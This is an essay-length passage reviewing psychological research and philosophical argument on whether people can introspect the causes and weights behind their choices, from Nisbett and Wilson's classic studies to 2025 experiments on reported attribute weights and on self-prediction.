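If someone asks for your mother's maiden name, it comes to mind at once. If they then ask how you retrieved it, you can probably say only that it came to you. Nisbett and Wilson take this example from the psychologist George Miller, who thought that people are conscious of the results of thinking but not of the thinking itself. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that the same is true of judging, choosing and solving problems. But people answer fluently when asked why they took a job or liked a film, so Nisbett and Wilson also had to explain where those answers come from.

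Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people explain their responses, they judge how plausible it is that a given cause would have a given effect. They base this judgment on theories they mostly share with the people around them, such as the theory that guests enjoy a party when they like the other guests. Suppose Owen says that he enjoyed a party because of the people there. On this account, he asked himself why people enjoy parties, and perhaps checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there, rather than examining what produced his own enjoyment.

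The account does not imply that explanations are usually false. If a stranger hits Ruth, she will dislike him and know why, because the blow is hard to miss and an obvious reason to dislike someone. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to fail when the real influence is easy to overlook or seems an unlikely cause, or when something else looks like a likely cause but had no effect. They thought that even a correct explanation comes from a theory that happens to fit the case.

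Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people have "a great storehouse of private knowledge". A person knows what she is attending to and what sensations she is having. They added that almost all psychologists and philosophers would say she knows her own emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. Ruth's intention to take the hill flat is one such plan.

### Stockings, cords and detergent

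In their best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had made a difference when asked directly. In a similar study with 378 people and four different nightgowns, people again chose the right-most item disproportionately often. The researchers discovered the position effect by accident, after failing to influence people's choices with the smell of the garments.

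In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, people named the wrong cause. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The room was full of poles, pliers, extension cords and other objects. After people found the easier solutions, he asked for another. Once they had been stuck for several minutes, he casually set one of the cords swinging as he walked around the room. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to one cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other.

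Maier then asked how they had thought of this. One participant said, "It just dawned on me," and a psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Some participants had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found did not help people solve the problem. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging had helped.

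Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, point to a result of Maier's that other writers often overlook. Every participant who described reaching the solution in more than one step also reported the hint. The people who did not mention it said that the solution had come to them all at once. Ericsson and Simon suggest that the hint was in these people's minds too briefly for them to remember it when Maier asked. This may well account for the missing reports, but it does not explain why people credited the twirling weight.

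Nisbett and Wilson also had 81 students memorise word pairs, some of them chosen to prompt particular answers in a later task. A student who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, should be more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such prompts, the share of students giving the expected answer rose from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave a pair as a reason for their answer. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked directly, about a third said the word pairs had probably influenced them.

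These answers are less damaging to introspection than they seem. If 10 per cent of students would have named Tide anyway and 20 per cent did so after the prompt, then the prompt made no difference to about half of those who named it. A student who said that she named Tide because her mother used it may well have been right. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for this by calculating an awareness ratio for each word:

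$$\text{awareness ratio} = \frac{\text{students who reported an influence}}{\text{prompted students who gave the answer} - \text{number expected without the prompt}}$$

The ratios ran from 0 to 244 per cent. For some words, nobody reported an influence, and for others, many more people reported one than the prompt had probably affected. Even at a ratio of 100 per cent, the students who reported an influence might not be the ones the prompt had affected. The ratios are also unstable, because with 81 participants a rise of ten percentage points amounts to eight people at most, and two or three more or fewer reports could change a ratio considerably.

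People also say they were influenced by things that had no measurable effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Of the students who had read that description, 86 per cent said that it had increased the extract's emotional impact, but the average ratings with and without it differed by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. In another study, 55 per cent of students who watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor said that the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, although it had no detectable effect. The result for the novel is open to doubt because a story about a drowned baby may be so upsetting that ratings were already near the top of the scale, in which case the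 description could have increased the impact without raising the ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged some of the weaknesses of these studies. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they also found that they were no better than their participants at predicting which influences would work. They accepted that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, but they did not report how many shoppers denied it. To show that participants in other researchers' experiments could not describe their own reasoning, they relied partly on unpublished interviews and on letters from two psychologists, Elliot Aronson and Philip Zimbardo, recalling what participants had typically said. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, concluded that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively.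 They also thought that the new data could not rule out the effect of participants' guesses about what the experimenters wanted.

### What observers guessed

A wrong explanation shows that someone lacks access to a cause, but not how they arrived at the explanation. Nisbett and Bellows designed their job applicant study to find out. They varied five facts: whether the application described the woman as attractive, gave her a superb academic record, mentioned that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or mentioned a serious car accident, and whether participants expected to meet her. Participants judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was. For each judgment, Nisbett and Bellows compared the average influence participants reported for the five facts with the observers' average guesses and with the measured effects.

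| Judgment | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of participants' reports with measured effects |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathetic | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants explained their judgments of intelligence very well, but observers did just as well, and the observers' guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured effects. Everyone in the culture knows that a good academic record suggests intelligence. The other judgments depended on influences that few people would suspect, and both groups missed them. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a person counts as aware of an influence only if she reports it more accurately than an observer given a general description of the situation.

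In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller objected that several of the studies by Nisbett and his associates used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the data on the job applicant and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes. The figures in the table are also weaker evidence than they appear, because each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, one for each fact about the applicant. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.14 from five pairs is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91.

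Averages can also hide self-knowledge. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the participants like the applicant one point more and the other half one point less, and each participant reported this correctly. The average effect and the average report would both be zero. Observers who guessed that the coffee made no difference would match both averages, even though each participant knew how the coffee had affected her and the observers did not.

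Smith and Miller also complained that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their thesis in a form that no evidence could refute. The thesis predicts that people will not explain their own behaviour better than observers can, but Nisbett and Wilson allowed for exceptions. A man may know from experience that he hates being slapped on the back by strangers, and he may know what he was paying attention to or trying to do. If he then explains his behaviour better than an observer can, they attribute his success to private knowledge of content and not to access to the process. This exception makes it hard to say what result would count against the thesis.

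Later researchers found that people can explain themselves better than observers can. In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, a 2014 review, Newell and Shanks cite three such studies and conclude that Nisbett and Wilson's claim about observers was far too strong. Adair and Spinner had earlier criticised treating similar answers from participants and observers as evidence that people lack introspective access, because the test is confounded. The two groups may agree because they share a theory, or because the theory is true and the participants have checked it against what they remember.

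### What the shoppers had to report

Ericsson and Simon thought that Nisbett and Wilson had mostly asked people for things they could not have remembered. On their theory, a person working on a task holds whatever she is attending to in short-term memory and can put it into words with little distortion. Other thoughts may displace it within seconds. She can then report it only if she has stored it in long-term memory and the question helps her retrieve it. If she never attended to what she is asked about, she has to infer an answer.

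In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson discuss, Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave some people a dummy pill, told them it would cause palpitations and trembling, and then gave them increasingly strong electric shocks. These people tolerated four times as much current as those who could blame their symptoms only on the shocks. When the experimenters told them they had taken more current than average and asked why, only 3 of the 12 people in the group said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. But as Ericsson and Simon point out, someone in one group of an experiment has no memory of why she behaved differently from people in another group, because she never made that comparison. The question also encouraged people to speculate. In one typical answer, a man said that building radios as a boy had perhaps made him used to shocks.

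Nisbett and Wilson could reply that a participant who had blamed the pill should at least have remembered thinking about it. When the experimenters asked, people typically said they had been too worried about the shocks to think about the pill. Either they had forgotten the thought, or they never had it and the pill affected them in some other way. The interviews took place after the shocks, so they cannot show which happened. Ericsson and Simon recommended having people think aloud during a task, or questioning them immediately afterwards about one particular trial.

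Newell and Shanks turned similar concerns into four criteria for testing whether someone is aware of an influence. The test should be reliable, meaning unaffected by things that do not affect the behaviour itself, such as a wish to look sensible. It should be immediate, and it should be sensitive, with the same cues available when people report as when they chose. It should also be relevant, with questions about the information that led to the choice. Newell and Shanks argue that the stocking study fails on relevance, a point Smith and Miller made first.

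Suppose that a shopper examines the stockings from left to right and prefers each pair to the one before if it is no worse. She finds each pair no worse than the one before, so she ends up with the fourth. Position has affected only the order in which she looked. She made each comparison on quality, so she is right to say that she chose on quality. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the one seen on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that person's choice.

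This defends the shopper's stated reason, but it also implies that she would not have picked the same pair if it had been on the left, and she probably thinks she would have. The proposed rule is also only a possibility, and many shoppers cannot have followed it, because they did not choose the right-most pair. Newell and Shanks rightly note that Nisbett and Wilson should have asked shoppers whether they had compared the pairs one after another. Since nobody asked, the study does not show whether the shoppers knew how they had chosen. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, welcome the demand for stricter methods but doubt that it justifies general scepticism about unconscious processes.

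*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that sceptics have mistaken the causes of a decision process for the process itself. The position of the stockings may have affected how the shopper compared them, but introspection could at best make her aware of the comparing. The article also argues that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning about a decision or remembering it afterwards. Both points seem right about the stocking experiment, in which researchers asked people to explain a choice they had already made. But they protect introspection from such experiments partly by limiting what it is supposed to reveal. Someone who wants to know what causes her to keep choosing badly would still have to find out in some other way.

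The line between content and process is also unclear. Nisbett and Wilson treat the professor's image of swinging monkeys as a result that appeared on the way to the solution, not as the process of solving the problem. But if anything a person can report counts as a result because it can be reported, then by definition nobody can report a process. Ericsson and Simon complained that Nisbett and Wilson had left the distinction undefined. In 1987, the psychologist Peter White judged that the original thesis had failed because it was "at present untestable", and that attempts to distinguish process from content had not succeeded.

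Leanings could fall on either side of this distinction. Ruth's leaning towards the canal flat resembles an evaluation, and Nisbett and Wilson thought people knew their own evaluations. But it also reflects how heavily rent, space and travel time count in her choices, which looks more like a fact about a process. Their thesis therefore does not make clear whether she can know that she is at 70 to 30.

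Wilson later gave up part of the claim. In his 2002 book *Strangers to Ourselves*, he maintained that people have to infer the causes of responses their unconscious minds produce. But he conceded that they have privileged access to the causes of responses they produce consciously, and that he and Nisbett had been wrong about those. On this view, Ruth may know that she decided on the hill flat because of an evening with her bank statements, but not know that sunshine at a viewing affected how much she liked it.

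### Reasons for a face not chosen

Confabulation is giving a sincere but false account of one's own reasons or choices. Doctors can often recognise it in patients with certain kinds of brain damage because the accounts conflict with obvious facts. Healthy people's explanations are nearly always plausible, which makes the false ones hard to pick out. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, therefore studied people explaining a choice they had not made, so that the researchers knew the explanations were in some way mistaken.

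Johansson and his colleagues used a hidden second card to swap photographs of faces, as they had first done in 2005, and asked people why they had chosen the face they were now holding. In the 2005 study, participants noticed no more than 26 per cent of the swaps, even counting those they mentioned only in an interview at the end. The researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness.

For the 2006 paper, researchers analysed explanations from 80 people, who each chose one face from each of 15 pairs and had four seconds to consider each pair. The researchers asked each person to explain six choices and swapped the photographs in three of those. Participants noticed 66 of the 240 swaps (27.5 per cent). After removing those cases and 23 unusable recordings, the researchers had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of choices that people had not made.

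When the faces were swapped, people readily explained choices they had not made. One said that the woman looked kind and reminded her of a friend, and another said, "I like big eyes". In 2005, independent raters found no difference in specificity, emotion or certainty between these explanations and explanations of real choices. Johansson and his colleagues had expected explanations of the swapped faces to be lower in all three. In 2006, the researchers counted different kinds of words and used a statistical technique that compares texts by which words tend to occur together. They also encouraged some participants to talk for up to a minute, in case longer answers revealed more. They found very few differences.

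People explain choices they never made as convincingly as real ones. This may be because they invent their explanations of real choices too, as Nisbett and Wilson would predict. But participants were holding a photograph when the experimenter asked about it, and many may have described what they liked about the face in front of them. The two sets of explanations would then be similar even if people could have said truthfully what had attracted them when they chose. Some of the reasons may also have been true of both faces. For example, a participant who likes big eyes may have chosen the other woman for hers.

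The task also made it easy to miss a swap. The faces were unfamiliar, the choices had no consequences, and people don't expect an experimenter to secretly switch what they chose. Someone who barely preferred one face might soon forget which it was. If Ruth spent a week deciding on the hill flat and her agent then sent her a lease for the canal flat, she would be much more likely to notice.

Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013 but guided participants through a detailed description of how they had made some of their choices. Participants noticed the swap in 80 per cent of the choices they described this way. The team concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but can become aware of it if someone directs their attention in the right way. The higher detection rate is stronger evidence that people remembered which face they had chosen than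 that they correctly described how they chose it. Talking about a choice at length might help a person remember the face even if she is wrong about her reasons.

### From past choices to intended ones

If Nisbett and Wilson are right, Ruth is applying a general theory about tenants when she says she took the hill flat "because of the rent". To conclude that she could not have detected her leaning beforehand, we also need the same-method premise, which is that people find out what they are going to choose in the same way as they explain what they have chosen. Without it, a person could know what she is about to do and be wrong about why.

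The stocking study does not support this premise. A shopper might notice that she favours the rightmost pair without knowing that its position is the reason. That would be enough for the tickle defence, which requires an agent to know her urge but not its cause, as long as the cause affects her choice only through the urge.

Some less famous evidence in Nisbett and Wilson's paper bears more directly on leanings. Stuart Valins and Alice Ray showed slides to people who were afraid of snakes, and played them sounds they believed were their own heartbeat. The heartbeat sped up when a slide announced an electric shock, but not when a slide showed a snake. Afterwards, these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were not their heartbeat, yet they did not report less fear of snakes. In most of the comparable experiments that Nisbett and Wilson found, people's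 behaviour changed without any reliable change in the feelings they reported. Nisbett and Wilson could obtain the correlation between behaviour and reported feelings for only five studies, three of them through letters to the researchers, and it was close to zero in all five.

If these people went closer to the snake because they had become more willing to approach it, they seem not to have reported the change. But the researchers asked how afraid they were, not how close they expected to go, and someone can be as frightened as ever and still know that she is now more willing to approach. Smith and Miller add that the lack of change in reported feelings was a problem for the theories behind these experiments, according to which people act differently because they have reinterpreted their feelings. Those theories could still be right if, as Nisbett and Wilson's thesis implies, people reinterpreted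 their feelings without being able to say so. But they may not have reinterpreted their feelings at all.

When researchers have asked people what they are about to do, the answers have been far more accurate. William Verplanck and Stuart Oskamp had people sort illustrated cards into two piles and state the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people put about 72 per cent of the cards in the right pile but stated a correct rule on only 48 per cent of trials. They seemed to know more than they could say. Donelson Dulany and Daniel O'Connell pointed out in 1963 that someone who does not know the rule will still get half the cards right by guessing. If $k$ is the proportion of trials on which people knew the answer, then

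$$k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k) = 0.718, \qquad \text{so } k = 0.436$$

which is close to the 48 per cent of trials on which they stated a correct rule. Dulany and O'Connell also found that people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials, as Ericsson and Simon report.

This result is strong evidence against the same-method premise for intentions that people carry out immediately. An observer with a general theory of card sorting could not have predicted each placement so well. But these people had already chosen a rule, and stating it may have helped them follow it. So the experiment shows that people can announce what they will do and then do it, but it doesn't show whether they can detect a leaning before they have decided.

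A researcher who wants to know which way someone is leaning also has to ask at the time. George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high-school students' opinions on busing children to integrate schools racially. A week or two later, they put students who agreed with each other into small discussion groups, along with a student they had briefed to argue the opposite case. Most of those who had favoured busing came to oppose it. When asked what they had originally thought, these students on average recalled having been against it, even though they knew that the researchers could check. If Ruth deliberates on Sunday and tries on Monday to remember which way she was leaning on Saturday, she may similarly report the view she holds on Monday.

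Adding a question to the stocking study would test whether the same-method premise holds for a leaning. After a shopper had examined all four pairs, but before she named one, the researchers could ask her how likely she was to choose each. If she relied on the theory that only quality matters, and saw no difference in quality, she should give each pair a 25 per cent chance. If she could detect her leaning, she should give the right-most pair a higher chance, even if she later denied that its position had influenced her. The researchers would also need a comparison group of shoppers who were not asked beforehand, to check that the question did not change what people chose.

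## How accurately people report the weights behind their choices

If Ruth could correctly report how much weight she gives rent, space and travel time, she could work out which way she was leaning, even without knowing why rent matters to her as much as it does. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people for their weights after a long series of choices. Their reports were far more accurate than Nisbett and Wilson's thesis would suggest. These experiments are the strongest evidence so far that people have some access to how they choose, although they concern choices people have already made.

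### A hundred choices between homes

In two of the studies, Americans made 100 choices, each between two imaginary rental homes. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, the quality of its kitchen and the amount of traffic nearby. Participants had to wait seven seconds before answering, which encouraged them to read the table. One study gave everyone the same 100 pairs, and the other gave each person a different set. In a third study, people chose between real films, described by users' ratings of things like plot and dialogue. At the end, they had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. Each study had about 240 participants after exclusions.

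Participants then reported how much they had cared about each attribute. They also said how far they had used each of three shortcuts:

- going by one attribute and ignoring the rest;
- giving equal weight to every attribute they cared about;
- noticing only which option was better on an attribute, so that a saving of £10 a month counts as much as one of £200.

Nobody can combine the first two, so there are six possible methods, including using no shortcut. Morris and colleagues fitted a model of each method to each person's choices. The models resemble the formula for Ruth's flats but restrict the weights in different ways. For someone who goes by one attribute, for example, one weight is 1 or −1 and the others are 0. The fitting gave a probability for each method and a set of weights averaged across the methods. In tests on simulated choosers, it identified the shortcuts in at least 80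 per cent of cases and recovered the weights almost perfectly.

Suppose Ruth takes a version of this test with only five attributes. Each weight measures how much the difference between the worst and best levels of an attribute on offer affects her choices.

| Attribute | Fitted weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| Short journey | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Low rent | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Floor space | 0.4 | 0.4 |
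| Good kitchen | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Quiet street | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If $f$ stands for a fitted weight, $s$ for a reported one, and a bar for an average, the correlation between the two columns is

$$r = \frac{\sum (f-\bar f)(s-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum (f-\bar f)^2 \,\sum (s-\bar s)^2}} = \frac{0.30}{\sqrt{0.38 \times 0.372}} \approx 0.80$$

and the average gap between them is 0.14. Ruth has a good idea of what matters to her, but she thinks that rent counts most when it is really the journey. That mistake could mislead her about her leaning. Suppose the canal flat and the hill flat have equally good kitchens and equally quiet streets. Her fitted weights put her at 71 per cent for the canal flat, as before. Her reported weights make rent count half as much again and the journey a quarter less, so that

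$$V = -1.8 + 0.5 + 1.2 = -0.1$$

which comes to about 48 per cent. She would mistake a clear leaning for a toss-up.

### What participants got right

Participants choosing homes did about as well as Ruth, and those choosing films did worse.

| | Homes, same pairs for all | Homes, new pairs for each | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
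| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average gap between reported and fitted weights | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Named the whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, so they could score a perfect correlation just by naming it. But excluding these people lowered the average correlations only slightly. People might also have done well just by knowing which attributes they had ignored. To check this, Morris and colleagues dropped every attribute that a participant claimed to have given almost no weight, and the average correlations were still 0.75, 0.80 and 0.51. Films may have been harder partly because good plots and good dialogue often occur together, which makes it difficult to tell which one attracts you.

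People knew less about their method, which they identified correctly 35 to 47 per cent of the time. Random guessing among the six methods would have been right about 17 per cent of the time, but if everyone had claimed to use no shortcut, about 40 per cent would have been right, because that is the share of participants across the studies who used none. The reports did contain some information, since people who used a shortcut were about twice as likely to report using one as people who did not.

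The researchers also described the home studies to decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. The 147 who had not already heard of the task underestimated how accurately people report their weights, expecting an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were the least accurate, with an average prediction of 0.32. However, the experts expected 36 per cent of participants to name the whole method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

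### Strangers who saw the same choices

Ruth could also learn her weights by self-inference, if she noticed that she kept picking the flat with the shorter journey. Morris and colleagues therefore matched new participants with people from the earlier studies. Each observer saw the same hundred pairs, learned after seven seconds which option the other person had chosen, and had to click on it. Observers then answered the same questions about that person and earned a bonus for accuracy. The choosers had received no such bonus, so any effect of the money would have favoured the observers.

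Choosers' reports still matched their fitted weights better than observers' reports did. The average correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. For homes, choosers' reports explained twice as much of the variation in fitted weights as observers' reports did, and for films five times as much. Choosers were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely than observers to name the whole method correctly, though the statistical evidence for this difference is weaker.

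This is a much better test than Nisbett and Bellows's job applicant study because each observer watched one person make a hundred choices. The researchers also scored each participant separately, so opposite influences on different people could not cancel out.

But working out nine weights in one's head from a hundred tables is hard, and the observers may have missed information that was in front of them, since the fitted model used only the choices. Because the model is also the standard for scoring the reports, no participant could do better than it. The experiment therefore shows that people know their weights better than another person who has watched them choose. It cannot show that they know more than a good statistician with the same data, and Newcomb's predictor might be such a statistician.

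### Why earlier studies found less

Psychologists have compared stated weights with fitted ones since the 1960s, mostly with less encouraging results. In studies such as Paul Slovic's from 1969, participants often made more than a hundred judgments and then said how heavily they had weighted each piece of information. The researchers estimated the true weights by linear regression. Morris and colleagues think researchers using this method often misjudged people because they assumed that everyone gives each attribute its own weight and adds up the results.

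Suppose Ruth always takes the cheaper flat, however small the saving. A linear regression gives a £200 saving twenty times the weight of a £10 saving, so it will describe her choices badly. It may also assign some weight to space if the cheaper flats she saw happened to be bigger. If she truthfully says that only rent mattered, the researchers will judge her report inaccurate because their model is wrong.

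Imprecise measurement can lower people's accuracy scores even when the model of their choices is right. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, developed a shorter test, which researchers have since given to language models in *Worth the Weight*. Participants made 14 choices, each between three homes described by six attributes, and then reported their weights. Because each person made so few choices, Cash and Oppenheimer estimated the weights with a model that starts from the average participant and adjusts to each person's choices. They later gave the task to 825 people, who chose between homes, jobs, colleges or romantic partners. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was about 0.5 for each type of choice, and 0.39 in a further study of songs.

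These correlations are much lower than 0.80, but they measure something different. Morris and colleagues compared the attributes within each person, so Ruth scores well if she knows that the journey matters more to her than the kitchen. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and compared people with each other, so their correlation is high if people who say they care more than others about the journey do give it more weight. If nearly everyone cares about journeys and hardly anyone about kitchens, Ruth could rank her own weights correctly just by knowing what most people care about. That knowledge would not tell her whether she cares about journeys more than Owen does.

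A score of 0.5 is also better than it sounds. When Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly as their stated weights implied, these perfect reporters scored only 0.59 to 0.65, because 14 choices are too few to estimate six weights precisely. A more practical measure is how often a person's stated and fitted weights favour different options. This happened in 14 to 17 per cent of participants' choices, compared with 6 or 7 per cent for the perfect reporters and about 67 per cent for people choosing at random. So errors like Ruth's change the predicted choice only occasionally, mostly when the options are closely matched.

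Cash and Oppenheimer argue that making over a hundred choices probably tires people and pushes them towards simple rules. They were criticising the older studies, but the same problem may affect the 2025 experiments, in which half the people choosing homes went by one attribute. In the shorter task, only about 8 per cent of participants said that any one attribute accounted for more than 70 per cent of their decision. Cash and Oppenheimer's own method has the opposite weakness. It pulls extreme weights towards the average, so someone who cares only about rent looks less single-minded than she is.

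### A contrary result about food

Farber's (2026) undergraduate thesis, *What You Bring to the Table*, reports that people had almost no awareness of the weights behind their food choices. In the study, 471 people made 27 choices, each between two foods that differed in nine nutritional and sensory attributes. They also ranked the attributes. Only 12.9 per cent gave first place to the attribute that counted most in their choices. Picking an attribute at random would be right 11.1 per cent of the time, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

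This result deserves less confidence than one from a peer-reviewed article, and 27 choices may be too few to measure people's weights. Morris and colleagues used a hundred because their simulations showed that measuring one person's nine weights accurately took a large number. With 27, the attribute that seems to count most may often be the wrong one, and then even a person who knew herself perfectly would fail the test. Farber could not identify a systematic strategy for 53.8 per cent of participants, who might have had none or might have made too few choices to reveal one. Participants may also have ranked the attributes by what they think should matter in food. Still, people may really know less about why they pick one snack over another than about why they prefer one home.

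In a conference talk, *Introspecting visual biases*, Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips (2026) reported that people can successfully introspect three classic biases in perception. This suggests that people may be able to introspect more than most psychologists assume. But these biases affect what people see rather than what they choose, so the finding makes it only a little more plausible that people can introspect the weights they give to attributes.

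### Differences between people

Participants in the 2025 experiments ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance at reporting their weights. Some of this variation is noise, because with only nine attributes to compare, someone whose true correlation was 0.80 could easily score anywhere from 0.3 to 0.95. Differences in how participants chose, how well the model fitted their choices and how well they understood the questions explained at most about a quarter of the variation in accuracy.

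Morris and colleagues also measured participants' reasoning ability, attention and experience with the kind of choice they were making, and had them rate their own ability to self-reflect. None of these clearly predicted how accurately participants reported their weights. A person who feels she has great insight into herself may therefore be no better at reporting her weights than one who doesn't. The researchers suggest that some people may be more accurate because they pay more attention to their own thinking while they choose, but the study did not measure this.

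People seem to differ consistently in how accurately they report their weights. Cash and Oppenheimer tested 239 people twice, a day or two apart, and the size of a person's error in the first test correlated at 0.59 with its size in the second. This matters for the tickle defence because an agent who uses a reading of her own urge has to know how far to trust it. Other people's average accuracy is a poor guide to that, and her own sense of insight apparently is too.

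### Whether the accuracy comes from introspection

Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most plausible explanation for the choosers' advantage, but accept that they have not proved it. They told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it later. People usually choose without such an instruction, as Ruth did at the viewings, so the results may overstate what they notice. The instruction cannot explain why the experts' predictions were so low, because the researchers had told the experts about it.

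Some choosers may have known their weights because they had decided on them. Someone who decides after five pairs to always take the bigger home can report her rule without having to detect it, much as Ruth knows her intention because she has just formed it. An observer has to work the rule out. The researchers acknowledge that many repeated, low-stakes choices may encourage simple strategies that are easy to report, but they reply that people who combined several attributes were also accurate. This is a good reply, because hardly anyone decides in advance to give kitchens a sixth of the weight of rent.

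The task also named every attribute that could affect the choice, both in the tables and in the questions afterwards. Shoppers in the stocking study had no such list, and few would have included the stockings' position if they had written one. So the 2025 results are compatible with people overlooking influences they do not suspect, but they count against the stronger view that people know the ordinary reasons for their choices only as well as an observer does.

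A more serious possibility is that choosers relied on private theories about themselves. Ruth might know from years of complaining about buses that she is the kind of person who hates commuting. She would then report a high weight for travel without having noticed what she did in the experiment, and a stranger could not match her. Morris and colleagues offer three replies:

- People with more experience of choosing homes or films should have better theories about themselves, but they were no more accurate.
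- Observers who resembled the chooser in age, sex and other respects should have shared more of her theories, but the resemblance explained only 1 per cent of the variation in their accuracy.
- Choosing from tables of attributes is unlike most choices people remember, so their old theories might not fit.

An earlier study by Cash and Oppenheimer gives some support to the reply about experience. In that study, parents of high-school-aged children knew their weights for choosing a school no better than other people did. The reply about resemblance is weaker, because a woman of Ruth's age and background might not hate buses as Ruth does, while Owen would know about it after listening to her complain for two years. These experiments did not compare choosers with their friends.

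Morris and colleagues propose a better test, in which researchers change how people choose in a way the participants could not predict. Subtle visual cues can alter the weight people give an attribute. If people who saw such cues reported the change correctly, a long-standing theory about themselves could not explain their accuracy. Morris and colleagues also suggest guiding people's attention to their own thinking as they choose, to see whether this makes their reports more accurate.

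### The same people a day later

Participants in all these studies reported their weights after choosing. Morris and colleagues believe that people probably had access to the process as it happened, but note that their experiments cannot establish this or show whether people know how they will choose in the future. People had at least seven seconds to think about each choice used to fit the weights, so the weights describe a leaning after some deliberation.

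In Cash and Oppenheimer's study, the weights people stated had an average correlation of 0.76 between two sessions, compared with only 0.47 for the weights fitted to their choices. Some of that difference is measurement error, but the researchers attribute much of it to people applying their preferences inconsistently. Participants' reports would probably have changed more if they had inferred their weights only from the 14 choices they had just made. The stability of the reports could mean that people know their lasting preferences, or that they have a fixed idea of themselves and repeat it when asked.

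Either way, the reports were useful for prediction. The weights people stated in the first session predicted 81.5 per cent of their choices in the second, while guessing among three homes would be right a third of the time. Weights fitted to the first session's choices did only slightly better, at 83.6 per cent. Even the predictions from stated weights relied partly on the choices, because the researchers used them to infer which values of each attribute a person preferred, such as a large or small garden. The researchers calculated the predictions themselves and did not ask participants which homes they would choose the next day.

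## Forecasting one's own later choice

Cash and Oppenheimer's participants did not have to forecast their own choices. People who make such forecasts can be wrong even if they know what they intend, as Ruth might be about what she will do on Friday.

### Deciding and predicting

Suppose a friend comes into a large sum of money, and you ask what he will do with it. He says he will probably gamble it away at the track. You suggest savings or home repairs. He agrees that either would be better, but says that he is only predicting, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. The philosopher Stephen White uses this case in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* to show that something can be wrong with a forecast even if it is accurate, since the friend speculates about his own conduct as if it were not his to decide.

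Intentions and predictions need different kinds of support. If Ruth is choosing between two flats and says "I'm going to take the hill flat", she can defend this with reasons for taking it, such as the rent. If she says "I'll probably end up in the canal flat", she needs evidence about herself, such as how she behaved the last time a letting agent rang. Someone who answers a question about their intentions with evidence about their habits is making a self-inference.

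The philosopher Berislav Marušić uses the term "epistemic evasion" for settling whether we will do something that is up to us by looking at evidence of what we are likely to do, rather than at the reasons for and against doing it. White thinks Marušić is right to worry about evasion but wrong to object to all such predictions. You might want to ring your mother on Mother's Day but know from past calls that you will probably say something cruel. Sending an email instead seems responsible, and your reason for sending it is a prediction about yourself. White replies that you can't settle today how you will speak once she is on the line, because you may well abandon whatever you resolve now. You can admit this and still accept that the cruelty would be your own doing.

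A prediction can also serve as an excuse. Pierre has promised to keep a friend's secret. He is bad at keeping secrets and expects to let this one slip eventually, so he tells it now, while it will impress the popular crowd. If we compare only the expected results, given how each person is likely to behave later, Pierre's choice may look as sensible as yours. White answers that you are trying to limit the harm your fault does, whereas Pierre is giving in to a temptation he had already judged too weak to justify telling. His forecast gives him no new reason to tell the secret. Its accuracy doesn't show insight either, since it comes true because he has stopped trying to keep quiet.

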